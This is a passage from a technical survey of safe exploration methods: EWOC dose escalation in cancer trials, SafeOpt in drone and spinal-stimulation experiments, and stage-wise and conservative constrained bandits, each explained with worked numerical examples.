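Doctors run a phase I cancer trial to find a dose that patients can tolerate, so that later trials can test whether it works. They raise or lower the dose according to the side effects in earlier patients, each observed for one treatment cycle of three to six weeks. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the dose at which a chosen proportion of patients, often a third, suffer a medically unacceptable side effect. Designers choose a lower proportion if the side effect could be fatal and a higher one if it is reversible. The risk is the probability that a dose causes such a side effect, the threshold is the chosen proportion, and a violation is any dose above the MTD.

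*Cancer phase I clinical trials* (Babb, Rogatko and Zacks, 1998) proposed escalation with overdose control (EWOC). After each result, a statistical model updates the probability of every possible value of the maximum tolerated dose (MTD). The next patient then receives the highest dose whose estimated probability of exceeding the MTD is at most a fixed level α, often 25%. The first patient receives a minimum dose that doctors already believe is safe. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) recommends stopping the trial if the first patient has an unacceptable side effect.

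Suppose a drug comes in five doses. The model currently gives a 5% chance that the MTD is 100 mg, 15% that it is 200 mg, 25% that it is 300 mg, 30% that it is 400 mg and 25% that it is 500 mg. A dose is too high if the MTD is lower, so 300 mg has a 20% chance of being too high and 400 mg has a 45% chance. With α = 25%, the next patient gets 300 mg.

To learn from this patient, the model needs to know how likely a serious side effect at 300 mg would be under each possibility. Suppose the chance is 80% if the MTD is 100 mg, and 60%, 33%, 20% and 10% for the four higher values. Bayes' rule then gives these new probabilities that each dose is too high:

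| Dose | Before this patient | After a serious side effect | After no serious side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 mg | 5% | 13% | 1% |
| 300 mg | 20% | 44% | 10% |
| 400 mg | 45% | 71% | 34% |
| 500 mg | 75% | 92% | 68% |

If the first patient has a serious side effect at 300 mg, the second gets 200 mg. Otherwise the second also gets 300 mg, because 400 mg still has a 34% chance of being too high. That chance falls to 26% if the second patient has no serious side effect, and to 20% if the third has none either, so the fourth patient then gets 400 mg.

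EWOC is a per-step constraint with a probability guarantee, where δ is 25% for each patient. In a trial of 30 patients, the expected number of overdoses is about seven. The 25% is a degree of belief, calculated from the model and its starting probabilities. If those were too optimistic, more than a quarter of patients may receive an overdose.

### Why a 25% chance of overdose is acceptable

A 25% chance at each step of exceeding the risk threshold would be far too high in driving, but patients in phase I trials usually have advanced cancer and have exhausted the standard treatments. A dose that is too low also harms them, because it uses up one of their few remaining chances of benefit. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* (Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 460 US trials in which 10.6% of the patients assessed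 for a response had one.

Tighiouart and Rogatko show that EWOC at level α picks the best dose for someone who considers an overdose (1 − α)/α times as bad as an underdose of the same size. At α = 25% the ratio is 3 to 1, and at 5% it is 19 to 1. With α = 5%, the patient in the example would have received only 200 mg, although under the model the MTD had an 80% chance of being at least 300 mg.

Many trials start with a low α and raise it as they learn more, on the reasoning that later overdoses are likely to be slight. A trial of the drug R115777, which began at the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia in 1999, raised α from 30% to 50%. After 33 patients, the recommended dose for the next one was 328 mg per square metre of body surface. At α = 50%, this dose was as likely as not to exceed the MTD. The 95% interval for the MTD still ran from about 160 to 536, so the patient could have received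 twice the tolerable dose. According to *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017), some versions of EWOC can also recommend incoherent escalation, such as a higher dose immediately after a patient has suffered an unacceptable side effect, which can't happen with a fixed α.

### Results against earlier designs

The most common design for these trials is 3 + 3. Doctors treat three patients at one dose and move to a higher dose if none has an unacceptable side effect. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose, and if two or three do, they conclude that the dose is too high. The rule needs no statistical model, but it ignores what happened at other doses. A later alternative, the continual reassessment method, generally gives patients the dose that a model estimates is closest to the MTD, without EWOC's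 extra protection against overdosing. In simulations that Tighiouart and Rogatko review, EWOC gave fewer patients doses above the MTD than continual reassessment did, but with a fixed α it was slower to find the MTD.

Rogatko and colleagues compared EWOC at α = 25% with accelerated titration, which treats one patient per dose until the first moderate side effect and then switches to 3 + 3. They simulated 1,000 trials in each of nine scenarios, with a target side-effect rate of 33%. EWOC consistently gave more patients a dose within 15% of the MTD. In the scenarios with the lowest MTD, close to half of patients had unacceptable side effects under three of the six versions of accelerated titration, while the rate under EWOC stayed near 33%.

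The evidence on safety is weaker than it looks, because those three versions started at the MTD and EWOC started well below it. The versions of accelerated titration with a lower starting dose were mostly safe. The study also came from EWOC's own developers, who did it after the US Food and Drug Administration rejected an EWOC protocol in 2012 and required accelerated titration instead. The agency asked for several patients at each dose once side effects appeared, and for a rule against raising the dose when at least a third of patients at the current level had unacceptable side effects, "even if the model recommends it". Like the hard constraints in the overtaking car's planner, such a rule holds even when the learned estimate is wrong. The agency had approved other EWOC trials, and Rogatko and colleagues knew of twenty published articles describing trials with the design.

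EWOC still averages risk over patients, since the MTD is the dose that a given proportion of all patients can't tolerate. If half of the patients are much more sensitive than the rest, one dose can be too high for them and too low for the others. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a lung cancer trial that accounted for such differences by setting each patient's dose according to their level of an antibody that neutralises the drug. They found that ignoring the antibody would have caused severe side effects in a high percentage of patients and given many others too little of the drug. A more recent version of EWOC, in Tighiouart and Rogatko's *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades* (2024), raises the dose more slowly after a moderate side effect than after a mild one.

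### How SafeOpt enlarges the safe set

EWOC relies on the assumption that toxicity rises with dose. Many devices have settings with no such order. For instance, an electrode array in the spine can send current between many combinations of contacts, some of which help the patient and some of which hurt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt for such problems. SafeOpt searches for the setting x with the highest value f(x), such as the strength of a muscle response, and may try only settings whose value is at least a limit h. A violation here is a value below h.

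SafeOpt starts with at least one known safe setting and predicts the rest with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over entire functions. The model treats the values at any group of settings as jointly normal, and a formula called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. With the usual kernels, this correlation fades with distance. Each measurement therefore makes the predictions for similar settings more precise and has little effect on distant ones. For every setting, the model produces an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which give a lower and an upper confidence bound:

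l(x) = μ(x) − β·σ(x) and u(x) = μ(x) + β·σ(x)

The multiplier β controls how cautious the bounds are. SafeOpt never lets a bound loosen again once data have tightened it.

The algorithm also needs a limit L on how steeply f can change. A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x already in it satisfies

l(x) − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h

Suppose a dial is at 3.0, the lower bound on f there is 1.0 above the limit, and f changes by at most 2 per unit. At worst, f falls to the limit half a unit away, so SafeOpt certifies every setting from 2.5 to 3.5 as safe. If it then tries 3.5 and finds a lower bound 0.6 above the limit, it can continue to 3.8. If the lower bound at 3.5 is no higher than the limit, the safe set can't grow from that point.

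SafeOpt has to divide its trials between settings that may be the best and settings that may enlarge the safe set. A setting may be the best if its upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set. It may enlarge the set if a true value equal to its upper bound would certify at least one new setting as safe. SafeOpt tries the setting from these two groups with the widest gap between its bounds.

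For example, suppose the lower and upper bounds, measured from the limit, are 1.0 to 1.4 at a dial position of 3.0, 0.6 to 1.7 at 2.8, and 0 to 0.8 at 3.5. The setting at 3.5 can't be the best, because its value is at most 0.8 and the value at 3.0 is at least 1.0. But if its value is 0.8, trying it would certify every setting up to 3.9 as safe. SafeOpt first tries 2.8, where the gap between the bounds is widest, at 1.1. Once that gap shrinks below 0.8, it tries 3.5. A simpler rule that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound can explore the edge of the safe set too little and get stuck at a local optimum, as it sometimes did in simulations by Sui and colleagues.

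They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries is within the limit, however long the run, and that it eventually finds a setting close to the best it can safely reach. This is an anytime safety constraint for a bandit problem. The constraint averages only over measurement noise. Because f(x) is the average response to a setting, a single response can fall below the limit even when the setting counts as safe.

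The stronger guarantee also made a practical difference in later simulations by Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), reported in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They compared SafeOpt with a method that guaranteed safety only for each step separately. To cover the whole run, they divided a 10% failure probability by the number of steps, which made that method too cautious to find the best setting. SafeOpt found it because its confidence bounds already covered all steps at once.

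### Thirty flights and a crash

The first real robot to use SafeOpt was a small four-rotor drone, the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used SafeOpt to tune two numbers that determine how strongly the drone corrects errors in its position and speed. They searched a grid of 10,000 combinations, including some that were certain to cause a crash. The drone started with a combination that was stable but performed poorly. In each test it had five seconds to move one metre, and the safety limit was set so that it could not perform much worse than it had at the start.

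In 30 tests, the algorithm found a much smoother and faster controller without trying any combination of settings below the limit. An ordinary optimiser, which starts where it is most uncertain, would have begun with an unstable controller. Even if the tests had been independent, zero violations in 30 would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

Berkenkamp and colleagues ran the experiment with a version of SafeOpt that lacks the whole-run guarantee. They set β to 2 instead of calculating it, certified settings from the model's lower bound alone and chose the kernel's parameters by judgement. In their later paper, they say that a constant β roughly limits the failure probability at each step, not over the whole run. If the model is right, a setting whose lower bound is exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe at β = 2. For 30 such settings, the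 union bound guarantees only that the chance of at least one violation is at most 68%.

The later paper, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), describes tuning a more complex controller to follow a target position closely, again with a safety limit only on performance. Aggressive controllers scored well because they moved the drone quickly, but they also amplified measurement noise, which can make a drone crash. The algorithm moved towards these controllers, and the researchers ended the experiment after the first serious crash.

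The researchers then added a second limit, on how fast the drone could rotate. With both limits, the algorithm stopped expanding its search before it reached the dangerous settings, and it still improved performance. It then tuned the drone for flying in a circle at 1 metre per second and used what it had learned to raise the speed safely to 1.8 metres per second. The crash came from a poor choice of what to limit, which the guarantee cannot correct. The cost models for language models have the same weakness.

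### Ten weeks of spinal stimulation

Sui and colleagues first tested SafeOpt for medical use on recorded data from rats with spinal cord injuries. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. The algorithm had to find a configuration that produced strong muscle activity. It very rarely chose an unsafe configuration, while an optimiser without a safety limit soon chose one.

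Their 2018 study tested a variant called StageOpt on a tetraplegic patient with an implanted array of 32 electrodes, who took part in 564 gripping trials over ten weeks. StageOpt first enlarges the safe set, then looks for the best setting within it. This helps when doctors measure safety and benefit in different ways. For example, they can begin by asking only whether a stimulation is comfortable. StageOpt chose the electrode patterns based on comparisons between them, while the researchers found the frequency and strength of the current by trying every option within a narrow range.

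StageOpt never chose an unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that it had found the entire safe region, and after about 400, its patterns clearly outperformed the best one the physicians had chosen. If the trials were independent, having no violations would mean, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate was below about 0.5%. But all the trials involved one patient, and StageOpt deliberately chose patterns similar to earlier ones, so they provide little evidence about the risk to anyone else.

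Another weakness in the evidence of benefit is that the model assumes the patient's condition and response to stimulation do not change, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge. If the patient improved with practice over the ten weeks, later patterns would have scored higher partly for that reason.

A later study, *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), used a related algorithm to stimulate individual muscles more selectively. After 132 initial trials with standard settings, the algorithm recommended the settings for 441 of the next 504, and therapists chose the rest. The patient's safety did not depend on the algorithm alone, because therapists supervised every trial and the researchers allowed only electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience.

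### Guessing how irregular the function is

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if β is large enough. In a standard version of the theory, which the 2018 paper uses,

β = B + R·√(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))

where R is a bound on the size of the noise and γ measures how much the data so far could reveal about f. B is an upper bound on a quantity called the RKHS norm of f, which measures how irregular f is relative to the kernel. A function with many steep ups and downs has a high norm, and doubling the height of every peak and trough doubles the norm.

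Nobody knows the norm of an unknown function. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) reviewed the mathematical descriptions of this norm and found none that could turn realistic prior knowledge into a number for B. As far as they knew, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had instead used a shortcut, such as setting β to 2, 3 or 4. Such shortcuts lose the guarantee, and engineers can't tune β by trial and error either, because the errors would be the violations they want to avoid.

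To measure the consequences, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of exactly 10 and ran each version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. They used δ = 1% wherever the theory called for a failure probability. In the table, performance is the share of the distance from the limit to the true maximum that the algorithm covered.

| Version | Runs with a violation, all functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Performance |
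|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

The guarantee should hold for each function separately, because an engineer has only one device to tune and can't know whether it is the worst case. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was 0.859%, below δ = 1%, but on the worst function 1,338 of the 10,000 runs included a violation.

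A stricter δ would not have made up for guessing the norm too low. In these experiments, lowering δ from 1% to one in a million would add at most about 2.2 to β, while the low guess made β 7.5 too small. Guessing too high is safe but can keep the algorithm from exploring. Even with the correct norm, 30% of runs never started exploring, because the safety margin around the first setting was too wide to certify any others. Violations also occurred when the norm was right but the kernel was chosen for a function that varied more slowly than the real one.

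Fiedler and colleagues propose a repair called LoSBO, which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. A measurement y at setting x certifies a new setting x′ if

y − E − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If a measurement is 1.3 above the limit, the error is at most 0.3 and the slope is at most 2, everything within 0.5 is safe. The Gaussian process only decides which of the certified settings to try, so a bad model can waste trials but can't cause a violation. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty and needs no δ.

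LoSBO also performed best in the tests, but its assumptions are demanding too. It needs upper limits on the function's slope (L) and on the measurement error, and normally distributed noise, which many models assume, has no upper limit. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10%, which is impossible when the function is unknown. They argue that engineers can judge these limits more easily than a norm, because both have a physical meaning. LoSBO also hasn't been proven to explore everything it safely could, and they suspect that it wouldn't in some unusual cases.

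*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) disputes this advantage, arguing that the maximum slope and error are also unknown and that the slope is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead deliberately overestimates the norm from the data. An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimates the norm from data, and the 2025 paper adds a proof that its complete algorithm is safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) argues that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they rely on a numerical bound on the norm.

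Either quantity is hard to estimate from data, because the data come only from settings that the algorithm already considers safe, and the function can change slowly there and sharply just outside. An estimate is reliable only with an assumption about how the unexplored settings resemble the explored ones. For a new device or patient, that assumption has to come from experience with similar devices or patients.

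### Safe regions that stay out of reach

Even with correct bounds, SafeOpt may never find the best safe setting. Suppose a stimulator is comfortable at settings from 1 to 3, painful between 3 and 5, and comfortable again from 5 to 7, with the best result at 6. If SafeOpt starts at 2, it will never try 6.

The algorithm tries only settings it has certified, so it can't pass through the painful range. It can't jump over the range either. To certify 5 from 2, it would have to show that the value stays above the limit for three units in the worst case, which would also certify 4. But 4 is painful, so no correct bounds can show this. The same argument applies to any gap, however narrow, unless the device's other controls offer a safe way around it. Measurement noise can also block the way if the only connecting path is too close to the limit for the algorithm to confirm it is safe.

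SafeOpt is therefore guaranteed to find a nearly optimal setting only among those it can reach from the start, even if a much better one lies beyond the gap. EWOC avoids this problem by assuming that toxicity rises with dose, which makes the safe doses a single range. SafeOpt can explore the far side if a simulation or an expert provides a second known safe setting there. Exploring by blending a new choice with a known safe one works when cost is a linear function of the choice, but it would not help here because an equal blend of 2 and 6 is 4, which is in the gap.

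## Limits on every round when cost is a linear function of the choice

If cost is a linear function of the choice, the cost of any point on the straight line between two choices lies between the costs of those two choices. So if both are safe, everything between them is safe too. As long as intermediate choices are available, a learner can therefore move from a known safe choice to any other safe choice without passing through an unsafe one.

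Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, give the example of a company whose app should engage users with notifications without driving them to opt out. Suppose the app sends reminders and special offers. Each reminder in a month adds 0.01 to the chance that a user opts out, and each offer adds 0.04, so five of each have an expected cost of 0.25. The company doesn't know these two numbers, or how much each kind of message adds to engagement, and has to learn all four from experience. In general,

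expected reward = θ·x and expected cost = μ·x

where x lists the features of a choice (here, the numbers of reminders and offers) and θ and μ list what each feature adds. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. A problem with this structure is a linear bandit. After each step, or round, the learner sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost for the choice it made. Because all choices share the same θ and μ, each result also carries information about choices the learner hasn't tried.

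The risk of a choice is its expected cost, and the threshold τ is 0.3, which is unrealistic but keeps the arithmetic simple. The known safe action is ten reminders and no offers, and its cost c_0 is 0.1.

### Protecting a running total

Conservative bandits constrain the learner's accumulated reward rather than each round separately. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website. After every round, its total expected revenue so far must be at least 90% of what the current version would have earned.

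If the current version earns 0.5 per round, each round that uses it adds 0.05 to a reserve, and a round that earns nothing takes 0.45 from it. Nine rounds with the current version therefore cover one round that earns nothing. The algorithm picks the version with the highest upper confidence bound on reward, then checks whether the reserve would stay at or above zero if every new version earned only its lower confidence bound. If not, it uses the current version for that round.

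With probability at least 1 − δ, the requirement holds after every round, but it lets good rounds offset bad ones. After 900 ordinary rounds, the reserve would cover 100 consecutive rounds with no revenue. A company that needs steady cash might accept this, but low earlier doses would not make an overdose acceptable for a patient. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same kind of requirement to linear rewards.

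Over a long run, the protection adds relatively little to the regret. Wu and colleagues prove that the added term grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, whereas the regret of ordinary exploration can grow with the square root. Building up the whole reserve before exploring would multiply the regret rather than add to it. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra term in the worst case, even if the total only has to be high enough at the end.

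### Moving away from the safe action

A stage-wise constraint has no reserve. It requires μ·x ≤ τ for the choice made in each round, whatever happened before. *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (2019) is an early treatment of this requirement, with an algorithm that explores first and exploits what it has learned afterwards. Pacchiano and colleagues combine the two by being optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost. When the learner has a finite list of options and can blend each with the safe action, their algorithm repeats three steps:

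1. It estimates θ and μ from all previous rounds and calculates confidence bounds.

2. For each option, it moves from the safe action towards that option until the upper confidence bound on cost reaches τ, or until it arrives.

3. It compares the resulting blends, along with the safe action itself, and plays the one with the highest upper confidence bound on reward.

Suppose the learner would prefer to send ten offers and no reminders. It estimates the cost of this plan at 0.4, give or take 0.2, so the worst plausible cost is 0.6. The share of the new plan in the blend can be at most

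(τ − c_0) / (worst plausible cost − c_0) = (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.4

The learner therefore sends four offers and six reminders. In the worst case, the cost is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is the threshold. With the true costs, it is 0.22. As data accumulate, the uncertainty shrinks and the share of offers can rise. It is 57% when the estimated cost of an offer is 0.4 ± 0.05, and 67% with perfect knowledge, which brings the true cost up to 0.3.

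The confidence bounds hold in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so this is an anytime safety constraint. It limits the cost in each round, averaged only over the noise in that round's cost.

Pessimism about cost creates a difficulty for learning. The best safe plan may lie outside the region that the data already support as safe, and a learner that settles for the best plan inside may never collect the evidence it needs to go further. Pacchiano and colleagues prevent this by enlarging the bonus for uncertain rewards. They multiply the reward's confidence margin by

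1 + 2(1 − r_0) / (τ − c_0)

where r_0 is the safe action's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If r_0 is 0.5, the factor in the example is 6.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023), in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits*, avoid the fixed multiplier. Their algorithm picks the choice with the highest optimistic reward estimate among all those that might be safe, then scales it down until it is certainly safe. If one direction is clearly better than the rest, the number of rounds in which the algorithm picks a wrong direction grows only with the square of the logarithm of the total number of rounds.

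### Actions, coin tosses and outcomes

Several guarantees in this literature apply to "every round" but limit different things.

| What stays within the limit | Requirement in each round | What can still exceed τ |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen action's expected cost | μ·x ≤ τ | The cost that actually results |
| The expected cost of a random choice | E[μ·x] ≤ τ, averaged over the learner's own coin toss | The action it draws, and the resulting cost |
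| The realised cost | P(cost ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ | The resulting cost, with probability up to δ per round |

Actions can be blended only if they can be mixed in proportions. If the company has only two finished campaigns and must send one or the other, it can't send 40% of the new one. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that in this case, if the two campaigns' costs are unrelated, no algorithm can learn while keeping every action within the limit.

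They therefore also analyse a weaker constraint from their earlier paper, *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2020). The learner chooses at random, and only the expected cost of the choice has to be within the limit. The share of 0.4 becomes the probability of sending the new campaign in each round. The average cost is still 0.22, but each user who gets the new campaign faces a cost of 0.4, above the threshold. After ten rounds, the chance that at least one action has exceeded the threshold is more than 99%.

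This may be good enough for a company that counts opt-outs among a million users, because the coin tosses average out. It protects a patient much less, because the patient receives only one dose, and a single toss decides it.

The term "hard constraint" can refer to different guarantees. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (Genalti, Stradi and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a limit that holds in every round with high probability, but applies to the expected cost of a randomised strategy. In the learner's first round, when costs are known only to be at most 1, the same formula gives an untested strategy a share of 0.2/0.9, or 22%.

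Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the cost that actually results. Their motivation is that an action can affect how unpredictable the outcome is, as well as its average. In their model, a larger dose of a drug increases both the expected toxicity and the random variation around it. If toxicity is proportional to the dose, the condition is

dose × (expected cost at full dose + κ·√(2·ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ

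where κ measures the size of the noise, much like a standard deviation.

Suppose the expected cost at full dose is 0.4, κ is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.3. A limit on expected cost allows 75% of the full dose. At that dose the expected cost equals the threshold, so if the noise is symmetric, the realised cost exceeds the threshold about half the time. A limit on realised cost with δ = 5% allows only 34% of the full dose. This δ applies to a single round, so 1,000 rounds could still include about 50 violations. If the same 5% has to cover all 1,000 rounds, the union bound lowers the dose to 23%. A separate failure probability covers errors in the estimate of μ.

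The method doesn't need to be given a safe action, but only because the model already includes one, a dose of zero, which has no cost and no noise.

In Dragazis and Pacchiano's experiments, the realised cost exceeded the threshold in 0.02% of rounds with their algorithm, compared with 13% to 24% with a method that limits expected cost. The difference reflects the two requirements, since the other method was never meant to limit realised costs. Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested their algorithm on NASA data about ageing batteries, with current as the dose and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated the model as the truth, so the test can't show whether real battery temperatures are close enough to linear for the guarantee to hold.

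### Why the limit applies to each situation separately

In many applications, the learner receives a context before it chooses, such as a patient's test results. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025, revised 2026) requires the expected cost to be within the threshold for every context. If the limit applied to the average over contexts, low risk for one patient could offset excessive risk for another.

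A learner that maximises reward will use this freedom. Suppose half of the patients in a trial are mildly ill and half are severely ill, and the doctors can choose any risk of side effects from 0 to 0.6. Each unit of risk brings one unit of benefit to a mildly ill patient and two units to a severely ill one. Under an average limit of 0.3, the best policy exposes mildly ill patients to no risk and severely ill ones to a risk of 0.6, twice the threshold, for an average benefit of 0.6. With a limit of 0.3 for each patient, everyone faces a risk of 0.3 and the average benefit falls to 0.45.

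Severe illness may justify a higher risk, in which case designers can openly set a higher threshold for those patients. Hutchinson and colleagues note that their method allows the limit to change from round to round. Under an average limit, the optimiser allocates the higher risk instead, based on where it brings the most reward.

Hu and colleagues still average over the learner's randomisation, so two patients with identical test results could receive different doses, one of them above the threshold.

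### The price of a small margin

The margin τ − c_0 between the safe action's cost and the threshold determines how quickly the learner can find out about other actions. In the notification example, the learner measures the cost of a blend and works out the cost of the full plan from it. Since the new plan makes up 40% of the blend, this multiplies any measurement error by 2.5, and the learner needs 6.25 times as many rounds to reach the same precision as it would by measuring the full plan directly. If the safe action's cost were 0.28 instead of 0.1, the new plan's share would be 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%, and the learner would need 256 times as many rounds.

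Choosing by coin toss takes fewer rounds, because the learner sometimes tries the new plan in full and measures its cost directly. If it tries the plan with probability 6.25%, it needs 16 times as many rounds as it would if it tried the plan every round. However, each full trial may have a cost well above the threshold.

For the blending algorithm, the regret bound of Pacchiano and colleagues is proportional to

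(1 + 2(1 − r_0) / (τ − c_0)) · d·√T

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and T the number of rounds. With r_0 = 0.5, the factor in brackets is 6 for a margin of 0.2 and 51 for a margin of 0.02. Their simulations showed the same pattern. With ten features and a safe action that cost nothing, learning was harder at a threshold of 0.2 than at 0.5 or 0.8.

The bound for the 2019 algorithm that explores first grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The comparison isn't quite fair, because that algorithm has to work without observing its costs.

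Some of the loss is unavoidable. Pacchiano and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are problems in which the regret of a long enough run is at least

(1 − r_0) / (21·(τ − c_0)²)

With r_0 = 0.5, this is about 240 for a margin of 0.01 and about 24,000 for a margin of 0.001. If the margin is as small as 1/√T, the regret can grow in proportion to T, so the learner never closes the gap to the best safe choice. The guaranteed regret of their algorithm depends on the inverse of the margin, while this lower limit depends on the inverse square. They leave open whether the square is the right rate.

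The regret bound depends on the safe action's reward as well as its margin. With a threshold τ of 0.3, a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a cost of 0.1 gives a ratio (1 − r_0)/(τ − c_0) of 2.5. One with a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.25 gives a ratio of 4, so the bound is worse even though the action has a higher reward. If the designers know that an action is safe but not what it costs, the learner can start by repeating that action until it has a cautious estimate of the margin. This takes longer when the margin is small.

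Genalti and colleagues study a setting where losses can change arbitrarily from round to round, while costs come from a fixed distribution. They bound the regret by the sum of two terms, one for staying safe and one for ordinary learning. The first, "safety complexity", depends on how much worse the known safe strategy performs than the best one, divided by the margin. The second, "bandit complexity", depends on the total loss of the best strategy and would be there without any constraint. If the safe strategy is nearly as good as the best, staying safe adds little regret.

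They prove a lower bound with the same two sources of difficulty, so neither is an artefact of their algorithm. But their upper bound also divides the bandit complexity by the margin, and they suspect a better analysis could remove this division.

Regret bounds don't count the reward lost when a safety limit rules out better choices. They compare the learner with the best choice that obeys the same limit, so a stricter limit also lowers the standard of comparison. Dragazis and Pacchiano's bound doesn't depend on δ, although in the example above, lowering δ from 5% to 0.005% reduced the permitted dose by almost a third.

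### When safe choices reveal too little

When costs are linear and the margin is positive, blends always provide some information about the choices beyond the safe set. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, study general cost functions. Their learner keeps a list of all cost functions that fit the data so far. In each round, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action that might be safe, and a second step replaces it with one that is safe under every cost function on the list.

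Each replacement can lose reward, but it can also provide information, because the cost functions on the list may give different values for the action the learner takes instead. Sridharan and Yoo define a measure of difficulty as the lost reward minus a multiple of this difference. If every replacement that loses reward is informative enough, the learner eventually rules out the wrong cost functions and stops losing reward. Sridharan and Yoo prove that if the average of this measure stays above zero no matter how the learner chooses replacements, any algorithm that stays safe has regret proportional to the length of the run.

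For example, suppose two cost functions are plausible for the company with two campaigns. Both put the cost of the old campaign at 0.1, but one puts the new campaign at 0.2 and the other at 0.5. Using the old campaign can never show which function is right, and the learner is not allowed to try the new one because it might be unsafe. If the new campaign is safe and would earn 0.3 more per round, the learner loses 0.3 in every round. If the second function instead put the old campaign at 0.12, enough rounds with the old campaign would show which function is right. The stimulator with two separate comfortable ranges in the previous section has the same problem.

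A linear cost function does not help if the margin is zero. Sridharan and Yoo give the case in which the threshold is 0 and the only known safe action is to do nothing. Doing nothing has a cost of 0 whatever μ is, so it provides no information about μ, and the blending formula gives every other action a share of zero. If all actions up to some size b are known to be safe, their algorithm has a regret of about (d/b)·√T.

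The difficulty comes from requiring safety in every round. Sridharan and Yoo show that the second step is unnecessary if the total violation only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because the learner can then take the proposed actions directly and learn from its violations.

Their impossibility result applies in the limit of very long runs. Their positive results assume that the learner can see how every action would have performed after each round, which a company testing campaigns usually can't do. For general cost functions, they show that a suitable algorithm exists but don't provide a practical one.

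Randomising gets around the impossibility but gives a weaker guarantee, because the limit then applies only to expected cost. The expected cost of a random choice is linear in the probabilities, however complicated the cost function is. In the example with two plausible cost functions, the learner could try the new campaign with probability (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1) = 50%, and would soon know which function is right.

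Hu and colleagues use such mixtures to obtain regret that grows with √T for a broad class of nonlinear costs, with a term that again increases as the margin shrinks. An earlier bound by Pacchiano and colleagues for nonlinear costs included the eluder dimension, which measures how many choices in a row can have costs that earlier observations fail to predict. Because this number can be very large, Hu and colleagues replace it with two conditions on the set of plausible cost functions. The set must not be too rich, and it must contain every weighted average of any two of its functions. They also give a counterexample in which the set is small but lacks such structure, and no comparable guarantee is possible.

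## Choosing sets of items when every set must be low-risk

An advertiser that shows several adverts at a time can be careful by showing fewer of them, whereas the company with two finished campaigns had to send one or the other. Hou and colleagues formulated their anytime safety constraint for choices like the advertiser's. In each round, the learner picks up to K items from a catalogue of L, such as three adverts out of ten, and then sees the reward from each item it picked. Researchers call this a combinatorial semi-bandit. "Combinatorial" refers to choosing a set, and "semi" refers to seeing a reward for every item in that set but none outside it.

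The risk of a set is the variance of its reward, or how widely the reward varies around its average from round to round. People often accept a lower average for a more predictable result. *A Survey of Risk-Aware Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) gives the example of someone with an important meeting, who may prefer a slightly slower route if its travel time varies less.

The learner does not initially know any item's average reward or variance. If the items' rewards vary independently, the variance of a set is the sum of its items' variances. The learner must ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every set it plays during the run has a variance at or below the threshold.

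Regret is measured against the best set whose variance is within the threshold. The variance is the only average in the constraint, and it describes the spread of possible rewards in a round, not the reward the advertiser actually gets.

### Why δ covers the whole run

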